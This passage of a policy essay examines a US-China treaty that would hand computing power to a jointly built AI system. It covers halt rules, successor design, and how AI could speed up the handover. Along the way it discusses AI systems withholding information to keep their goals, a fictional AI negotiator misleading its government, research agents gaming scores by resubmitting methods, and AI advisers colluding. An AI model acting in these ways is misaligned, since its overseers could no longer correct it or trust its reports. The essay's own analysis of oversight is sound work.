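If the trigger is vague, such as "a substantial increase in capability", the parties will still argue about what "substantial" means. They could name the test, the number of attempts and the score that starts a halt, and accept that the score will sometimes be wrong. In the example, a rule that halted the transfer whenever the top of the plausible range passed 64 hours would cause many false alarms. Given METR's range, it would stop the transfer once the central estimate reached about 28 hours, less than double the starting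 level. A rule based on the central estimate would interrupt the work less often, and the parties could combine it with a smaller safety margin.

Even a careful rule will miss some cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that ordinary contracts work because people interpret them in light of law and custom. In an example they borrow, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. If its rewards cover only the boxes, it knocks the vase over. A human worker walks around the vase even if her contract doesn't cover vases, because she knows that breaking things has consequences.

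Two rival states have much less of this background to draw on. A neutral panel could fill gaps if the states let it see the tests, though both would be reluctant to show outsiders how their defences work. The joint system shouldn't be the arbiter, even though its purpose is to enforce the treaty, because the question is whether it has itself become too capable.

### A new version from the same process

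The parties could also keep the approved version in place while they build its replacement by the original procedure, with a written design, joint training and separate tests by each side. This keeps the main advantage of Wei Dai's proposal, that each parent can watch the successor being made. Building a replacement works better than a retest when the new capability comes with new ways of reasoning, because the engineers can make the rebuilt system easier to inspect.

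But replacing the system is slow. If building takes eight months and testing takes four, the replacement will be ready after a year, and moving over the four tenths of the chips that the old system holds would take another seven weeks at the same pace. The parties could shorten this to less than six months by always having the next version under construction, so that only the tests and the transfer remained when a system passed its limit. They would also need to hold the replacement's capabilities to a known level, or it could outgrow its own design before it started work.

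The old version should have little part in designing the new one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI that predicts people will rewrite its goals may withhold information to preserve them. In contract theory, an employer has to buy out a worker's advantageous contract before the worker will accept a new one, and the first contract determines the price. They suggest designing an AI's original rewards to be easy to change later. For instance, an AI that is uncertain about its objective may value human corrections as information.

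This conflicts with the design of Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, which would be hard to correct even if both countries acted together. A better compromise might be a system that accepts changes only if both governments sign them, with the waiting period described above.

Replacing the system would also reopen the question of whose interests it should serve. The parties might have agreed at first to give their interests equal weight. If a year of unexpectedly fast progress then showed that one party understood the technology much better, that party might ask for more weight.

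### When one side predicted the growth

Such a party might have a claim under the original design if the designers had followed a result about parties with different beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two nations deciding whether to build one powerful AI system together. An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi suggests that the system should maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch shows that fixed weights are inefficient when the nations disagree about what will happen.

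In his example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. Both therefore prefer this plan, which is a bet on what the robot will see.

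The general rule is that a policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off, only if each party's weight changes with the accuracy of its forecasts:

new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the party gave to what happened.

The policy must also use each party's own beliefs to estimate how much an action would be worth to that party. If both parties have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's rule is correct.

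Suppose two countries start with equal weights. One thinks fast AI growth is 80% likely, and the other thinks it is 20% likely. If growth is fast, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 4 to 1. If growth is slow, they become 1 to 4. Two years of fast growth would make the ratio 16 to 1 if neither country changed its forecast. A country that updated its forecast after the first year would lose less weight in the second.

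Each country's share depends on how much both sides value a partial share as well as on the weights, so a weight of 4 to 1 doesn't necessarily give the first country 80% of everything. In the cake example, the robot would give Alice the whole cake, because 4 × 30 is more than 4 × 20 + 20. If half a cake were worth 27 to each of them, the robot would divide it evenly despite the unequal weights. Governments probably value basic security much more than additional wealth, so an efficient joint system might protect the losing side's essential interests even with very unequal weights.

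Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule in a small simulated world. An agent moves across a frozen lake that has two kinds of goal, one for each party. The first party believes every move succeeds, and the second believes the agent slips on one move in five. When moves always succeeded, the agent headed first for the second party's goal, but turned towards the first party's goal after eight successes in a row, a run that was only about 17% likely under the second party's beliefs. In a slippery version of the lake, the first slip reduced the first party's weight to zero, because that party had considered slipping impossible. Governments should therefore not let their share of a joint system depend on a forecast of 0% or 100%.

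Desai and colleagues also simulated how the losing party would assess its prospects along the way. On the lake without slips, the second party expected to do well until the agent turned, and then its expected reward fell sharply. They warn that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

### Would the loser accept?

In the case of the half-finished transfer, the loser would probably refuse. Suppose, crudely, that a weight of 20% gives it 20% of the benefits, that a conflict would destroy a fifth of all the benefits, and that each side's chance of winning the rest equals its share of the chips in the fight. If the joint system stayed neutral, the two countries would have equal chips and the loser could expect 40% by fighting. If the joint system sided with its rival, the loser would have 30% of the chips and could expect 24%, which is still more than 20%.

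If the joint system enforces the agreement, accepting becomes the loser's better option only after more than half of each country's chips have moved. Until then, the parties could set a minimum weight for each side. In this example, the minimum would have to be at least 24% if the system would enforce the bet and 40% if it would not. With the 40% minimum, the ratio between the weights could not exceed 1.5 to 1, and most of the benefit from betting would disappear.

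Critch and Russell (2017) recognise this limit in *Servant of Many Masters*, where they write that the approach could help negotiations if the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. Critch adds that Pareto optimality alone is not a fair basis for agreement, since a system that served one party and completely ignored the other could qualify. A usable scheme would have to give each side at least as much as it could get alone.

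The fast growth that pushes the joint system past its limit also settles the bet. The country that has just lost most of its weight would then be asked to approve a more capable system that mainly served its rival. It could use its veto to renegotiate the bet, and its rival would know this when the two countries signed.

Critch also warns that parties may misstate their beliefs or exaggerate what they could achieve without a deal. His model assumes that the parties already know one another's beliefs and have stopped learning from each other, which is not true of American and Chinese intelligence services. The model also assumes that the parties do nothing after they build the system, but in practice a country that had bet on fast growth could speed up research to win, while its opponent could try to lower the test scores. Critch and Russell leave the case of parties that keep control for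 later work.

The result would be better used for small bets on events that neither government controls. The parties should exchange evidence before betting, because their disagreement about growth may come partly from facts that only one of them has.

### Letting the system design its replacement

A joint system capable of 100-hour tasks might design a successor faster than the two governments could. The governments could set fixed limits, such as a maximum number of chips and a duty to obey a shutdown order signed by both, and let the joint system choose everything else.

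One of contract theory's main results is that decisions the contract leaves open should belong to the party whose choices most affect the joint outcome. As the system improved, that might increasingly be the system. But the result would support giving it those decisions only if it gained from good outcomes, as a new owner profits when the business does well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare selling the firm to an AI with giving it the true human utility function, which nobody knows how to do.

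The fixed limits could also lose their meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an AI whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, such as the movement of atoms. If the AI adopts a better model in which atoms are not basic objects, the old goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

A treaty could run into the same problem without any exotic physics. Suppose it forbids training runs above a certain size, and a later system learns continuously while it works, with no separate training run. It would then be unclear whether the limit covers everything the system does or nothing.

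De Blanc proposes translating the old goal into the new model. His method matches the states of the two models so that their predictions about the results of actions and about what the AI will see agree as closely as possible. The AI then values each new state according to the old states it corresponds to.

He tried this on an AI that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The AI thinks the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. His program started from random guesses and kept improving them, and the best of ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one. The AI still wanted the right-hand end, as a person would expect.

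The middle square of the new corridor is less clear, because the program matched it about half to each of the old corridor's two middle squares. If the AI had wanted the second square from the left, it would have valued the new second square fully and the new middle square about half as much. (This example is based on de Blanc's numbers but is not in his paper.) Treaty terms often resemble the middle squares, because they record a compromise between two positions. A country might find that the successor's half-match favoured its rival, but have no obvious mistake to point to. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it becomes impractical for large models.

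The joint system would also have to decide whether to trust a successor smarter than itself. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 MIRI technical report by Fallenstein and Soares, studies how an AI could reason reliably about its own future versions even if they are far more intelligent. A designer who could predict each of the successor's decisions would already be as capable as the successor, so the designer has to find general reasons to expect good decisions without knowing what they will be.

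One natural approach is for the AI to require a proof that its successor will act only on true conclusions. But if the successor reasons by the same formal rules, Löb's theorem rules out a general proof, because a consistent system powerful enough to include ordinary arithmetic can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The AI could approve a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation would be weaker at reasoning than the last. Researchers have found partial ways around this for idealised agents, and probabilistic evidence may be enough in practice. Neither gives two governments the kind of guarantee they might want from a system that controls their chips.

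Proofs can still be useful for narrower promises. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that each change a program makes to itself should carry a proof, so that people can establish properties of the whole system even as it changes. This might work for a rule about which signatures a shutdown order needs. It would be much harder to prove that the system treats both countries fairly, because fairness has no agreed mathematical definition.

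The parties could limit growth to fourfold per generation and test each generation, which would help a little, but errors could still accumulate. If each new generation independently had a 95% chance of preserving the approved design, the design would survive ten generations only about 60% of the time.

The parties could also watch when the system asks for advice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that accepting human decisions is worse for a misaligned AI than for an aligned one, so a system's willingness to ask could be a useful sign of alignment. Counting requests would not be enough, because a misaligned system could ask often about things it did not care about. Until such methods have worked on less powerful systems, a joint system should propose parts of its replacement for people to examine but have no authority to install them.

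### A timetable for the halt

No published plan covers this case. The timetable below is a proposal that combines the first three responses and leaves out the fourth.

| Time after the check | What the parties do | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Stop upgrades and transfers, and forbid use of the new technique in national systems | Either side can start the halt alone |
| Two weeks | Make the transfers equal and restore the last approved version | The restoration goes ahead |
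| Two months | Establish what caused the jump and whether the system passed its limit | A neutral panel decides |
| Six months | Test the newer version, then raise the limit or reject it | The approved version stays, and no more chips move |
| 12 to 18 months | Install a jointly built replacement, or end the handover at its present size | The handover ends at its present size |

If either side can start a halt alone, a government that dislikes the next transfer may falsely claim a breach. To discourage this, the parties could require the side that called the halt to transfer its next tenth first if the panel finds no breach. That would briefly reduce its chance of winning a conflict to about 45%, a significant penalty but probably not enough to stop it from reporting a serious danger.

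The restoration in the second row is the most important step to rehearse. Before the first chips move, engineers from both countries should practise replacing a running version with an earlier one, including on systems that hospitals and power companies use. The earlier version may not be able to work with records and software that the joint system has helped to write, and the parties would then be reluctant to switch back when they most needed to.

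Ending the handover at 40% might be an acceptable result. The joint system and either country would together hold 70% of the declared chips, which could be enough to deter the other country from breaking the agreement. The two powers would give up on a system that could restrain both of them at once, but the joint system could still side with whichever country kept its word.

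## Could AI itself shorten the handover?

AI could probably take months off a handover, but much of the work would still depend on how fast factories, inspectors and parliaments can act. AI progress would also make each approval go out of date sooner. If half the work in a two-year stage became ten times faster, but the doubling time of AI capability fell from four months to two, capability would grow more during the shortened stage than over the full two years at the old rate.

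### Which work gets faster

The table groups the work of the five stages by how much AI is likely to help. Nobody has measured this, so the grouping is a judgement.

| Stage | AI may speed up | Likely to stay slow |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare computing power | Comparing chip lists with sales records | Visiting sites and counting chips |
| 2. Install verification | Designing devices and finding flaws in their code | Making the devices and fitting them |
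| 3. Build the joint system | Drafting terms, writing code, alignment research | Building a trusted data centre, ratifying the design |
| 4. Test it | Writing tests and reading the results | Watching the system over time, deciding whether it passed |
| 5. Transfer authority | Forecasting shifts in power, checking records | Moving each portion and inspecting before the next |

Superintelligent systems might eventually speed up some of the physical work, as they do in the chip swap in *AI 2027*. But two governments that used such systems to install their safeguards would have to trust the systems before the safeguards worked.

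Waiting is also hard to shorten. Running a thousand copies of the joint system for a day would reveal many of the same mistakes as running one copy for a thousand days, but not faults that appear only after a copy has built up months of records.

### Half the work, ten times faster

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the time saved when only part of a job gets faster. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the job takes this fraction of its original time:

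(1 − f) + f/s.

If AI makes half of a 24-month stage ten times faster, the stage still takes 12 + 1.2 = 13.2 months. Even if AI did its half instantly, the other half would take a year.

| Share AI speeds up | Stage length at 10 times the speed | Stage length at 100 times the speed | Capability growth at 10 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 24 months | 64-fold |
| 25% | 18.6 months | 18.1 months | 25-fold |
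| 50% | 13.2 months | 12.1 months | 10-fold |
| 75% | 7.8 months | 6.2 months | 3.9-fold |

The last column assumes a four-month doubling time. To stay within the fourfold limit used earlier, AI would have to speed up about three quarters of the work tenfold. Raising that speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold helps much less than finding more work AI can do.

The doubling time may not stay at four months, however. The 13.2-month stage is about 1.8 times shorter than the original, so if AI progress speeds up by more than that factor, capability would grow more than the 64-fold expected over the original stage. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a doubling of the pace, which would cut the doubling time to two months and give 97-fold growth in 13.2 months. METR's lower figure for all developers, 1.4 times, would give about 25-fold growth, still less than 64-fold.

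The formula overestimates the time AI would save, for two reasons. First, it assumes that the tasks are done one after another. If diplomats draft the terms while engineers install devices, faster drafting saves no time. Second, it leaves out the time people need to check what AI produces. If checking the AI's half of the work took three months, the stage would take 16.2 months.

### Automated alignment research

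The best evidence of a large speed-up comes from alignment research, which the parties would need to build and test the joint system. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

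For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, then a separate program scored the result. Agents could read one another's results but not the test questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

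Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. Their best methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human proposal, and did so on all seven faults the researchers tackled. The agents had an advantage because they could try roughly 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

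Another experiment is closer to what a handover would need. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data to correct an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. If this worked for a joint system, the last approved version could do much of the safety training for the next one within days. But the 65% was measured with the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

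The agents were fast because each trial was short. Five agents can train 150 models in 15 hours if each model takes half an hour. If a fault appeared only in week-long runs, 150 trials would take them 30 weeks. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder faults to appear only in long runs, and warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. During a handover, AI might then speed up progress on the national systems more than work on making the joint system safe.

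Some alignment work has no score to improve and depends on judgment, such as deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about how a system will behave once it has real power. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without trying to deceive anyone. People are unreliable judges in this kind of work, and agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people overlook. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here an error might be discovered only after the joint system controlled the chips.

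Their argument is mostly theoretical, but it identifies interpreting test results as the step in stage four that the parties should be slowest to automate. AI can write and run thousands of tests, but people should still decide what the results mean, and that decision is part of the slow share of the work.

### Faster talks

AI might also help the two sides agree on terms. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller arguing over a basketball shirt with a customer played by an AI. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had one of 50 untrained human mediators, and the rest had none.

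| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be chance (p = 0.53). The AI mediator did calm the sellers, whose messages became less negative after it spoke. It also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. It may have helped the two sides find better deals when they cared about different things, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

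The mediators could see how much each side valued a refund, an apology or the removal of a bad review. A mediator between Washington and Beijing would lack this advantage, because a government would not willingly tell anyone which chips it was most prepared to give up.

An experiment on group agreement measured time more directly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and returns the statement that wins this simulated election. The members then criticise it, and the system revises it.

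The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants preferred the machine's statements to human mediators' more than 56% of the time, as *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports, and the groups were less divided afterward.

The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. But each round still took about 15 minutes, because people had to read, write and vote. If a human mediator would have added five minutes to that, using the machine instead saves only a quarter of the time. *Habermolt* (2026) makes the same point about such systems in general, that they speed up the mediator without reducing participants' effort.

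An AI system that searches for treaty wording with broad approval may settle on a vague phrase that each side reads differently. Negotiators could also use AI to find such ambiguities and draft clearer wording. That would take longer at first, but it could prevent a much longer halt during the transfer.

### Institutions at human speed

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could soon produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that AI's research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

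Human decisions would not speed up to match faster technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy later wrote that if the administration had been forced to decide within a day, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine a version in which technology keeps its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

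They think AI could help people keep up. AI forecasters could warn leaders about a policy's effects, and AI advisers could check arguments and design better rules. But they expect new treaties to take years to negotiate, and doubt that even superintelligence would necessarily speed this up much. They therefore want governments to adopt AI tools early, while officials still have time to learn which advice to trust. When they wrote, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best public models.

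Kokotajlo similarly told 80,000 Hours that people thinking at normal speed would limit how fast society could change, even if their assistants thought 100 times faster, but that it would still change much faster than it does today.

The argument is persuasive for choices that need public consent. Tessler and colleagues mention an American effort to write fairer rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patients praised it, but it took 20 years. Better drafting would not have removed the need to persuade the people affected. The argument is less persuasive for decisions that a few officials can make under rules agreed in advance, such as a halt after a failed test. Agreeing on such rules early could save more time than getting faster advice.

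### Whose adviser?

Each government would have reason to doubt both its own AI adviser and the other's. An American system that recommended moving the next tenth of the chips might be right, or it might be serving American interests. It might also have aims that neither country gave it, like the Chinese AI negotiator in *AI 2027* that misled Beijing.

A good AI adviser can also be very persuasive. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. The same skill could convince a minister of something false. Leaders who knew this might ignore even sound advice, which would then do little to shorten the handover.

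MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could get around the secrecy problem by sharing their countries' secrets with each other, outputting only the agreed deal, and forgetting everything else. Such delegates might have let Japan prove its strength to Russia in 1904. But each side would need to be certain that the other's delegate had forgotten, and verifying that would be at least as hard as counting chips.

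### Separate advisers

If each country uses its own adviser, a fault gets through only if both advisers miss it. Suppose each adviser misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of faults. But if half of each adviser's misses come from a shared blind spot, both will miss about 5%.

AI systems are likely to share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues warn that similar data and training methods make the errors of AI systems more alike than those of different people. In the alignment experiment, the agents and the monitor that looked for cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8. Under Plan A, independently trained AIs would watch one another, which is better. But the plan also requires companies to publish their training methods, which could make those AIs more similar.

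A second adviser also brings more false alarms. If each adviser wrongly objects to 10% of safe steps, independently of the other, at least one will object to 19% of them, and people will have to settle the disagreements. Separate advisers are worth this delay before a transfer of chips, but probably not for every line of code. The advisers protect the governments only if they don't collude against both, so any messages between them should be in text that people on each side can read.

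### Shared open tools

The two governments could instead use the same tool and inspect how it works. Anthropic has published the software that organised its research agents, so Chinese researchers could examine that, but not Claude, the private model that did the work. They would have little reason to trust Claude's assessment of a Chinese system.

An open model would be better, because each country could run its own copy and compare the answers. But a country that wanted to cheat could also practise in private until it found a way to fool the model, and neither side could tell from the weights what the model would do in every situation.

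Scher and Thiergart consider a stronger version, an AI evaluator trusted by both countries that could examine a secret system and report only whether it passed. They think this would be very useful but depends on favourable developments in AI. The parties would also have to prove that the tested system was the one in use. Protected areas on AI chips could help, though existing chips may not withstand an attack by a major power.

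Arms inspectors have had an easier task, because no instrument comparable to theirs can detect whether an AI will cause harm later. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors used neutron measurements to tell a banned missile, the SS-20, from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts from either country could check such a measurement against an objective standard.

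### Checks that people can follow

People could check the AI's work if the AI explained it in a form they understood. In the alignment experiment, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any result, so it could not change its explanation afterwards. This is a good rule for a handover too, but it produces a lot of reading. The agents wrote papers on 1,601 methods, and at an hour each, one person would need 40 working weeks to read them.

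Reading a random tenth would take four weeks. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, most often an agent resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. If readers recognised all the cheating they saw, they would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 39 in a random tenth. But the sample would have only a 10% chance of including any particular case, such as the one that mattered most. Sampling can therefore expose an unreliable adviser without showing that a specific piece of advice is sound.

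People will also be able to check less of the work as it gets harder. Bowkis and colleagues expect that people may be unable to follow some arguments for the safety of a superintelligent system. The parties could refuse to rely on such arguments, but then the handover would be slower or the joint system less capable.

Until the parties have better methods, they should use AI mainly for work whose results are easy to confirm. Engineers can try out a way to fool a sensor the same afternoon an AI adviser reports it. They learn much less from a report that no such way exists, so the parties should not shorten the inspection because of it.
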